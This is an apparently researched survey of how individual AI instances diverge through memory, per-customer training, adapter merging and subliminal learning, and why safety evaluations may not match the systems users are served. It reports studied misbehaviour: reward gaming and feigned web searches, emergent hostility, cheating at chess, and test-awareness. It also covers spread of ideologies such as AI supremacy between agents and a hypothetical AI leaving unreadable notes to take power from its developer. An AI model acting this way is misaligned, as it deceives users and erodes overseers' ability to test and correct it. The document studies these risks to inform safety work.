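Li also reports that many users' facts can share one table without interfering, though this holds only if their trigger phrases differ. If two people store something under "My doctor is", the later entry overwrites the earlier one, and personal facts tend to begin with such common phrases. Li's server avoids this by writing a user's rows into the table before each request and restoring the originals afterwards. The experiments used invented facts and models of at most 1.22 billion parameters. With 1,000 facts stored together, the models ranked the right answer first only about a third of the time.

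### Learning while reading

Test-time training goes further and changes some weights while the model is processing text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built layers whose short-term memory is itself a tiny neural network. For each new word fragment x, the layer takes one training step on the tiny network's weights W:

W_new = W_old − η∇ℓ(W_old; x)

Here ℓ is the error on a practice task that the layer builds from x itself, such as reconstructing a hidden part of x. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the step size. The task needs no human labels, so training can continue as long as there is text to read.

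Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used a more familiar practice task, predicting the next word. Their model compresses what it reads into its weights instead of keeping the whole text at hand. Ordinary training had set its starting weights so that a few steps of this practice would work well. With 128,000 word fragments of context, the 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times faster than one that attended to the full text.

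Both papers use the technique to handle long documents, and neither proposes a personal model for each user. But if the provider saves the new weights and loads them in the next session, the same technique gives each user a permanently separate model. If the provider discards the weights when the session ends, two users who upload different contracts have different weights only until they close their chats. The technique is then a form of CL1, the level at which nothing outlasts the session.

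### Start-ups that train a model for each customer

The start-up Engram, founded in 2025, wants permanently separate models. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast, co-founder Jessy Lin says that in the future each person's model will be "really different from the other person's model" and from the big laboratories' models. Her co-founder Dan Biderman expects hundreds of millions of such models. The company says on its website that its models are always training.

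Lin argues that much of what people want a model to learn is private or conflicts with what others want. Two companies may do the same task in incompatible ways, and a single shared model can't learn both as its default, so some of the divergence would be deliberate.

For now Engram trains one model per team. It works with companies such as Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey, whose products hold years of a team's documents and conversations. Biderman says training for individuals would work too, but teams are easier to start with because they have collected more material. The method needs direct access to the weights, so it is simplest with open models. According to AI Engineer's *Engram*, the company combines what it trains into the weights with structured notes and document search.

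An option between storing text and changing weights is to store a model's internal values. The model computes a set of these for each word fragment it reads so that it can refer back to them. Engram's launch announcement, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, describes a 70,000-word contract that takes up about 400 kilobytes as text and more than 100 gigabytes in this form. Engram's founders have worked on training a much smaller set of such values ahead of time to stand in for the document in later sessions. The base weights don't change, but users can't read the stored values as they could a note.

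Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports on training two open models that also had notes about three workspaces (a fictional law firm, a fictional office-supplies business and Engram's own files). Engram trained adapters for the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for using too much computation. The trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models with the same notes but no adapters.

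A model trained once on an early version of its notes still beat the untrained model after 23 million tokens of edits to those notes. Engram concludes that the training taught the model how to use notes, such as when to check an original document, rather than what they contained. So two customers' adapters might contain few of their secrets and still give them assistants with different working habits, which affect many more answers than a single remembered fact does.

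Training on the documents directly works less well, as Jack Morris, another co-founder, explains in a talk in AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026). If a model trains on a set of financial reports until it can reproduce them almost perfectly, its output can collapse, and it struggles to answer questions unless the question and answer already appear together in the reports. Continuing the original training on new synthetic material is more promising, but it can overwrite earlier learning, which includes safety training, and the model may then need more training to behave like an assistant again.

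Morris's team also found that improvement levelled off as the model mastered the exercises they had generated. Engram is working on a loop in which the improving model writes harder exercises for itself. Each customer's model would then generate its own training data, so two models could diverge even if their customers stopped using them.

A start-up called Trajectory updates its customers' models once a week and leaves them unchanged in between, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup to Build AI’s Missing Feedback Loop*. It hopes to move to daily updates. First Person Labs was seven months old when Hornstein reported on it. It aims to make models more personal, which it could do with notes as well as with weights.

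### Narrow training with broad effects

Customers fine-tune a model to change one thing, such as its knowledge of their contracts, but other things can change as well. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples where the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

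On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave none before the training. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not show the broader change. The model seems to have learned something from the deception about what kind of assistant it was, and applied it beyond coding. A version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

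In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which would contain only 8,192 numbers on the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example. But the effect can be easy to reverse, as researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 when further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

Harmless traits can spread too. OpenAI has described how rewarding a "Nerdy" personality during training spread talk of goblins. This narrow reward had wide effects, but all users share the model, so it did not make users' copies diverge. If a company rewarded its own model for a house style, however, it could get similar side effects that no other customer saw.

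### Safety training lost to ordinary data

Customers rarely train on deceptive code, so it matters more whether ordinary data weakens a model's safety training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a general-ability task, one after the other, in both orders. The model usually forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task. In the worst case, its accuracy on questions that test for social stereotypes fell from 98% to 51% after it trained on 2,261 common-sense questions. In the opposite order, its accuracy on the common-sense questions fell by 17 percentage points.

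The losses also differed between groups of people. One of the safety tasks was to label statements about 13 groups as toxic or harmless. Later training on each of three general tasks reduced accuracy most for statements about Muslims, and in one case the worst-affected group lost 10 points more than the average. A customer who checked only the overall score would miss these differences.

Ung and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose the safety task has left the model with weights at which its error on that task is at a minimum, and later training moves the weights by Δθ. The error on the safety task then rises by approximately

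½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ ½ ρ‖Δθ‖²,

where H describes how sharply the error curves around the minimum, ρ is the curvature in its steepest direction, and ‖Δθ‖ is the distance the weights have moved. Two of the three safety tasks had sharper minima than the general tasks, so the same movement could do more harm. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting across the tasks.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied the commercial arrangement in which a customer uploads data and the provider fine-tunes a model on it. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training, then trained rank-8 adapters, each on one of three harmless datasets: 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. They also ran versions in which one example in ten was harmful. The table shows how often the resulting models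 complied with harmful requests, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Training | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Harmless data, with replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| One example in ten harmful | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| One example in ten harmful, with replay | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

The first row directly measures divergence between customers. Three customers who started from the same safety-trained model and uploaded nothing objectionable would get instances that complied with harmful requests 66%, 6% and 46% of the time. Testing the original model would not reliably predict how any of these instances behave.

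"Replay" in the table refers to the method that worked best overall, dark experience replay. The provider saves some harmful requests from the original safety training (250 for the maths and film datasets) along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. While the customer's data trains the model, an extra penalty discourages it from giving those requests different scores:

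loss = error on the customer's data + λ × (new scores − saved scores)²

λ sets how much the penalty counts. Performance on the customers' tasks fell only a little, from 24.8% to 22.0% of maths problems solved and from 95.4% to 94.4% accuracy on film reviews.

Anchoring the weights worked less well than anchoring the behaviour. Another method penalised changes to the individual weights that seemed most important for safety, but the maths model still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests. This suggests that how far the weights have moved is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests, although a different penalty setting might have worked better.

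When one training example in ten was harmful, the models with replay also refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that only looked dangerous, compared with about 1% for models without it. A method that kept such refusals to 3% or less worked at this level of contamination but failed when one example in five was harmful, and compliance with harmful requests jumped to 55.6%. Customers' instances could therefore differ in excessive caution as well as in excessive compliance.

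All these methods also need the cooperation of whoever runs the training. A provider that fine-tunes on its own servers can add the penalty to every job, but a business that downloads an open model and trains it in-house may not know that it should.

### The same data with a different seed

Two instances can end up with different weights even if they learn from identical data. During fine-tuning, software makes random choices, such as the order of the examples, based on a starting number called a seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed.

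On ordinary test questions, the 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on sentences designed to mislead a model that relies on word overlap. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on questions of this type ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Two customers could therefore receive models that score equally well on the provider's standard test but behave quite differently on unusual inputs.

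BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary less between runs. This variation is often hard to compare across newer models because researchers tend to average results over seeds, as Ung and colleagues did with three. Averaging makes sense for comparing training methods, but a customer gets a model from a single run.

### From single training runs to continual updates

All of these results on side effects and lost safety training come from fine-tuning a model once on deliberately chosen data, and most of the models are old or small. A personal assistant that learned from a few conversations each day would be updated far more often, with much smaller changes each time.

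The formula from Ung and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect. Its limit on the damage to safety training is proportional to the square of the distance the weights move. If 100 updates each move the weights a hundredth as far as one fine-tuning run, and all point in the same direction, the limit is the same as for the single run. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out and move the weights only about a tenth as far (√100 × 1/100 = 1/10), so the limit falls to about a hundredth.

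Real use would fall between these cases. A person who asks for many kinds of help would push the weights in many directions, while someone who always wants agreement, or a company that rewards the same behaviour every week, would push them in one direction. The formula is an approximation that holds only near the starting weights, so it becomes less reliable as updates accumulate.

It also assumes smooth change, but Turner and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can appear suddenly during training. A model that seems unchanged after 50 small updates might therefore change noticeably within the next ten. However, the self-trained models that Shao and colleagues examined, which come closest to continual updating, became less safe gradually over 200 steps.

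The fine-tuning results probably apply better to services for companies than to personal assistants. Engram and Trajectory train on large amounts of customer data in distinct rounds, and each round closely resembles the procedure that Alssum and colleagues tested. Nobody yet offers weight updates to consumers on a large scale, so there is little evidence about the effects of many small updates from one person's conversations.

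## What instances pass on to one another

Chatbot companies keep each user's notes separate, and Engram and Trajectory train separate weights for each customer. Other arrangements let instances learn from one another. A team can share a notes file, a provider can train one model on everyone's conversations or merge separately trained adapters, and one instance can read what another wrote. All of these can make instances more alike, but they can also spread a fault from one instance to the rest.

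### Shared notes

Claude Code reads a text file named CLAUDE.md when it starts work on a project. Several copies working on one task can read the same file, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes as an early form of shared memory. The copies then share part of their state, and their behaviour converges on whatever that part covers. If one copy records that a test fails unless the database is running, the others don't have to discover it themselves.

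Instances can pass on bad notes just as easily as good ones. If a team's file contained the line about short answers from Cahyono's experiments, instances would presumably leave out some safety information for everyone on the team, including people who like long answers.

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen points out that instances without a memory feature can still share memory through a codebase or a company's Slack workspace. A coding agent that opens a file another agent wrote last month will often follow its conventions and may repeat its mistakes.

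### One update for everyone

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, does the opposite of per-user learning. It trains its own coding model, Composer, on what all its users do, and it can ship a new version to them as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle in March 2026. (RL is reinforcement learning, the training by reward that Engram also uses.)

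Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version. Software turns users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up, into reward signals. Cursor then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. Doing this quickly matters because the feedback is then about the model that Cursor is training, not one from several versions ago.

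In a comparison between groups of users, the process made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users 3.13% less likely to send dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor had earlier trained Tab, its code-completion model, in much the same way. One new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer can drift several times a day without diverging between users, because everyone shares one model. One person who rewards flattery hardly affects an update computed from billions of pooled tokens, but a habit that most users reward reaches everyone, including the people who dislike it.

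Mistakes in the reward also reach everybody. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

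Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Such versions would bring back some of the divergence that a single model avoids.

### Merging adapters

A provider with many separately trained adapters can combine them afterwards. Write Dᵢ for the correction that customer i's adapter makes to a weight matrix W (the product BA of its two thin matrices). The simplest merger averages the corrections from n customers:

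W' = W + (1/n)(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

Suppose each correction consists of a part S that all customers share and a private part Pᵢ. The average correction is S plus the average of the private parts. If the private parts of 100 adapters are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about a tenth as large as any one of them. Averaging therefore weakens what only one customer taught its instance and keeps what they all taught. A security hole introduced by one firm's data would probably fade, but a slight loss of caution shared by all 100 adapters would remain at full strength.

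Adding the corrections without dividing by n keeps everything each copy learned from its customer at full strength, including the faults. With or without the division, the sum only roughly predicts how the merged model will behave, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that popular merging methods pass on misalignment as well as expertise.

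Merging depends on the common base model. The number in row 12, column 40 of one adapter's correction applies to the same weight as the number in that position in another's, and the rest of the network is identical. Two models that started from different random weights have no such correspondence.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a shared base model also lets traits pass from one copy to another through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than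 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code (the emergent misalignment described earlier). They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions.

When teacher and student came from different base models, the owl preference generally did not pass. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for why the base matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at the base and takes one small training step towards copying that output changes its weights by

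ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals η‖JΔ‖². A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. A student with a different base has a different J. The two no longer combine into a square, and its step can point anywhere. The argument covers one small step and doesn't predict which traits come along.

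Instances of one base model meet this condition by definition. Later experiments suggest that they can pass on more than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess test that a model can win only by tampering with the game. They altered a teacher's internal values so that it nearly always cheated, then trained three students on number sequences it produced. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did this on 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names, though their training data contained neither names nor French.

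The same team tested whether teacher and student must share a base model, using a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

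However, transfer can occur without a common base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted a transfer only when the student ended with a stronger preference than every control. This happened in 97% of runs between copies of one Pythia model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities, which a provider can easily obtain for its own instances, copies of one model had no consistent advantage.

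Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, call the effect fragile but warn that attackers could use it to poison training data. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, it appeared only at certain adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question, including the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

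Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The dispute matters less for per-customer instances, because providers would normally train adapters and a product tends to use one system prompt throughout.

In all these experiments, one instance is trained on another's output. The same thing happens when a provider trains its next model on conversations, or when a company fine-tunes a new assistant on its old assistant's work, but not when two assistants with frozen weights only chat with each other. Checking the text for objectionable content would not be enough in these training cases. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used text closer to ordinary writing than number lists are. A version of GPT-4.1 that fine-tuning had made misaligned answered questions about itself, and an original copy trained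 on those answers became slightly more misaligned than the model that wrote them. But Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much any of this matters with the large, mixed datasets of commercial training.

### Ideas that instances read

Text can also change an instance that only reads it. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues put six agents to work on a shared coding project. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an ideology and instructions to spread it. The researchers had used another model to rewrite such prompts over many generations, keeping those whose ideology spread best.

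Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers warned it at the end that its context was about to disappear. They counted an agent as converted only if its final notes clearly advocated the ideology. In one run with copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, the first agent's messages about whales led others to adopt the cause and start a project on preserving whale sounds. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 also adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not.

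Whether an idea keeps spreading depends on how many new instances each convert goes on to convert. Call this number R:

R = n × q,

where n is how many instances a convert reaches before someone wipes its context, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the idea. If R is below 1, the idea dies out. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas in the agents' instructions brought q close to zero. Lowering n worked too. When the first agent could message only one colleague, who would then have had to persuade the others, the idea usually went no further. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

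### Values that favour their own spread

Mallen argues that values are more likely to spread if they lead an instance to seek long-term influence. Most values give an instance no reason to care what later instances value. An instance that wants long-term influence does have a reason, because later instances that share its aims will help achieve them. It is therefore more likely to write those aims into any memory that others will read. Such values raise both n and q in R, because the instance looks for readers and tries to persuade them. Many of these values are dangerous, and a rare disposition that did little harm in one session could become common through shared memory.

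Mallen's example is an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but now and then it leaves a note, in a form people can't read, urging later instances to secretly improve matters. The notes accumulate until the concern is strong and constant enough to motivate taking power from the developer. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear case. The risk also doesn't apply to all shared learning. Where people decide what to reward, as they do at Cursor, an instance has no straightforward way to leave a message for its successors.

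A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objected that selection on memory is weaker than selection in training. Reinforcement learning tests vast numbers of small weight changes, while notes can only steer a model whose weights stay the same, so if training did not produce a power-seeking model, notes probably won't either. Notes that help with the current task should also outcompete notes that serve a long-term plan, because many more rounds of selection reward them. On this view, shared memory would spread sloppy work and cheating on tests well before it spread power-seeking.

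The reply was that deployment gives an instance something to protect. A training exercise leaves nothing behind, but an agent on a long project will encounter its own earlier work, so it more naturally thinks about its successors. The commenter accepted this but still doubted that readable notes could turn current models into schemers, while allowing that other kinds of memory might be worse. The results of Papadopoulos and colleagues fit the commenter's view fairly well, because harmful ideologies spread less readily than harmless ones even though the researchers had bred both to spread.

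### The spiral personas

People have already carried AI personas from one chat to another. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden surge around the start of April, nearly always beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The personas shared many themes, including spirals, recursion and their own awareness.

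Users helped the personas spread. They posted "seeds", which are prompts for bringing out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and Lopez found that about half of those tried worked even on GPT-5. They saved "spores", files that define one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model. They also published long manifestos, many with the stated aim of getting into the training data of future models. Lopez calls most of the relationships between users and personas parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but considers many others harmless.

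One reader replied that the users might have believed they were helping fellow beings in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists rather than hosts. Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* keeps the biological comparison but applies it to the copied text pattern. In this view, the persona is more like a symptom, and even a sincere, kind one could belong to a pattern that harms people. Douglas predicted that separate strains would appear, some suited to long private relationships and others to public posting. Douglas also wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection.

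Similar personas don't prove that anything spread, because instances of one base model resemble one another anyway. If GPT-4o tended to talk about spirals with receptive users, it would have done so in thousands of unconnected chats. Lopez thinks it was almost the only model to bring them up unprompted. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly found that words such as "resonance" and "echoes" kept turning up in their evolved prompts, largely regardless of the ideology. The seeds are better evidence of spread, since users are known to have copied them, but Lopez's method could find only people who posted in public and can't show how common the phenomenon was. In all these cases a person did the copying, but a shared memory would let instances copy from one another directly.

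### Isolation or sharing

Suppose a provider runs one instance for each of its million users, and one instance in 10,000 picks up a serious fault. If the instances are isolated, about 100 people have a faulty assistant. If all the instances read from and write to one store, the fault could reach everyone. Sharing also spreads useful lessons. If a lesson stays with one instance, it helps only that user, and the other instances must each make the same mistake to learn it.

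Sharing also makes repair easier. Cursor had to fix its reward only once, and the next version of Composer went to all its users. If the instances were isolated, someone would first have to find the 100 faulty ones.

As a middle course, Mallen suggests that a provider keep several independent memory banks and periodically delete them or restore an earlier version. Faults then stay within one bank, but so do lessons, and each deletion loses some of both. A provider could also let only approved lessons pass between banks. This is more practical for written notes than for training data, because a reviewer can read and judge a note but would see nothing wrong with a list of numbers from a model that cheats at chess.

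## Which instance was evaluated

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in safety tests. Six months later, the company may have changed the assistant's instructions and filters several times, and the assistant will have collected notes about its user. The card may then no longer describe the assistant its readers use, though they tend to assume it does. Anyone relying on the test results needs to know which system produced them.

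### Four systems under one name

Testing often begins before training ends, on saved copies of the weights called checkpoints. A result from an early checkpoint describes a model that the public will never use. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released version. However, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but readers learn less about the public version from it.

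The released snapshot is the final set of weights, frozen under a version name. People use the served system, which combines the snapshot with a system prompt, filters and settings such as how much randomness to allow. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's card for those two products, they are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers (screening programs). If a tester gets Mythos 5.1 to answer a dangerous question, a Fable user might therefore not see the answer.

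The route a request takes can affect the response. *The name is not the model* compares two serving routes. On one, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt, which never happened on the other. The caller couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of software had added it.

After months of use, one user's instance consists of the served system, that user's memory and any adapter. How well a test result applies to that instance depends on what the test measured. A user's stored notes about underwater cameras probably have little effect on whether the model knows enough chemistry to be dangerous. But stored memories changed both refusals and flattery in experiments, so test results for those behaviors may carry over less well.

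### Tracing a test to the system in use

Two 2026 audits looked for a chain of custody, a checkable link from a published safety test to the system a user is being served, and found none.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They checked whether each company's most recent safety report gave a unique identifier for the tested version and described the methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. They also checked whether customers could still request that version, and whether an answer from the service could be traced back to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it, which they call a round trip. The table gives some of their counts.

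| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Instructions for requesting one fixed version | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the dated version each general name points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
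| A way to check that the served version is the tested one | 0 |

The companies publish serious tests but don't link the results to specific versions of their models. OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its card for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version the scores belong to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

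One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported it. Whenever no company seemed to have a property, the pair searched documentation and archived web pages for a counterexample. Their evidence is limited to what companies make public. It shows that outsiders can't verify whether a company served what it tested, but it isn't evidence that any company served something else.

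The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and covered 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. It checked whether each provider's public documentation gave a version label for the tested model, an identifier for the served version that customers can see, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead the company to test again or narrow its earlier claims. No provider met all three requirements. The team also ran four small experiments on live services. Behaviour varied between different hosts of DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated identical requests. Without a chain of custody, outsiders could not tell what caused the variation.

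The two samples probably overlap, so the audits are not fully independent, but they used different criteria and reached the same answer.

Even a version name with a date in it may not identify a single configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested this using system_fingerprint, a field OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration that had produced it. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, to six OpenAI model names, and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each. The name with the fewest different fingerprints, a version dated May 2024, had 37, and the name with the most had 223. No single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers.

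A new fingerprint may only reflect different hardware, so these counts don't measure changes in behaviour. They do show that the fingerprint field can't confirm that today's system is the one somebody tested last month. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" when nobody can recover the system it was about. An unbound claim may still be true. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4o the week before had no way to tell whether the findings still applied.

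Buying a model through another company adds another way for the instance a customer uses to differ from the one evaluated. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. *From Models to Services* (2026) observes that a reseller's customers cannot verify which model is answering unless someone builds an extra mechanism for it.

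### Whether the testers had memory on

The audits' criteria concern the system that a provider serves to everyone. To judge a user's own instance, a reader would also need to know whether the tested system had memory and, if so, what was in it.

System cards give little help in identifying which instance was evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on disallowed content, images, simulated conversations about mental health, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads) and health advice. None of these headings mentions memory, by then an everyday feature of ChatGPT, but the headings alone don't show whether the test accounts held any notes. Google is more explicit in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, which says the products it tests include its most advanced systems with "personal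 intelligence", its name for personalisation that draws on a user's own data. But that general statement doesn't show how much personal history the testers used.

A useful card would also describe the stored notes, including how many there were, who or what wrote them and how long they had been accumulating. Reporting only whether memory was on is not enough, because a new test account with memory on has an empty store and should answer much like an account with memory off.

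Pulipaka and colleagues' tests with stored memories are already available in Inspect Evals, an open library of model tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create. Anyone with access to a model can run them with a single command. The memories are invented, though, and the cases are deliberately hard.

OpenAI has a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and other models graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release,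 and later compared the forecast with what happened.

Across about 1.3 million conversations and several releases, forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was its use of the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. The simulated conversations were also harder to recognise as tests than conventional ones. A detector model labelled at least 99% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of both the simulated and the real conversations.

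If the saved part of a conversation includes the notes that ChatGPT had loaded, the new model answers with the same notes as that user's instance. The method is then the closest thing to testing instances in their real states. But it tests one reply at a time, so it misses what the new model would have remembered afterward. The results are also averaged over users, which can hide a few badly faulty instances.

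Williams and colleagues also found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. System-prompt updates may explain some of this variation. Even so, a rate measured in a model's first week could be misleading by its last week.

### How test results expire

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain why the problem gets worse once a model's weights change during use. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, knows little about exploiting security flaws and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months.

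Some users are security researchers, and CodeBot picks up their knowledge of attacks without anyone intending it. Others object to refusals, often with good reason, so an assistant that learns from satisfied users comes to treat objections as a sign that it should comply. CodeBot might also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more carefully. Every finding in the original report is now out of date, even though no one has attacked CodeBot. Barez writes that an evaluation of such a system has a half-life, and wants reports to give a validity horizon, meaning how long the results can be expected to hold.

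Barez excludes stored memory from this argument, on the grounds that people can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to expect weight changes to be harder to repair, but the distinction matters less for whether test results expire. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested became more compliant with harmful requests when they had memories, with no change in their weights. A tester can, however, return an instance to the state that the original tests described by deleting its notes.

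In January 2026, Barez thought this kind of learning was still fairly far off for the leading models. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of safety researchers, five of the seven who answered saw a less than 50% chance that agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. One respondent remarked that a model that learns over time in effect becomes many different models to guard against.

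The number of tests quickly becomes unmanageable if a model is tested again after each change. In the February 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day. A model that learns from everything it encounters may also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without getting safer.

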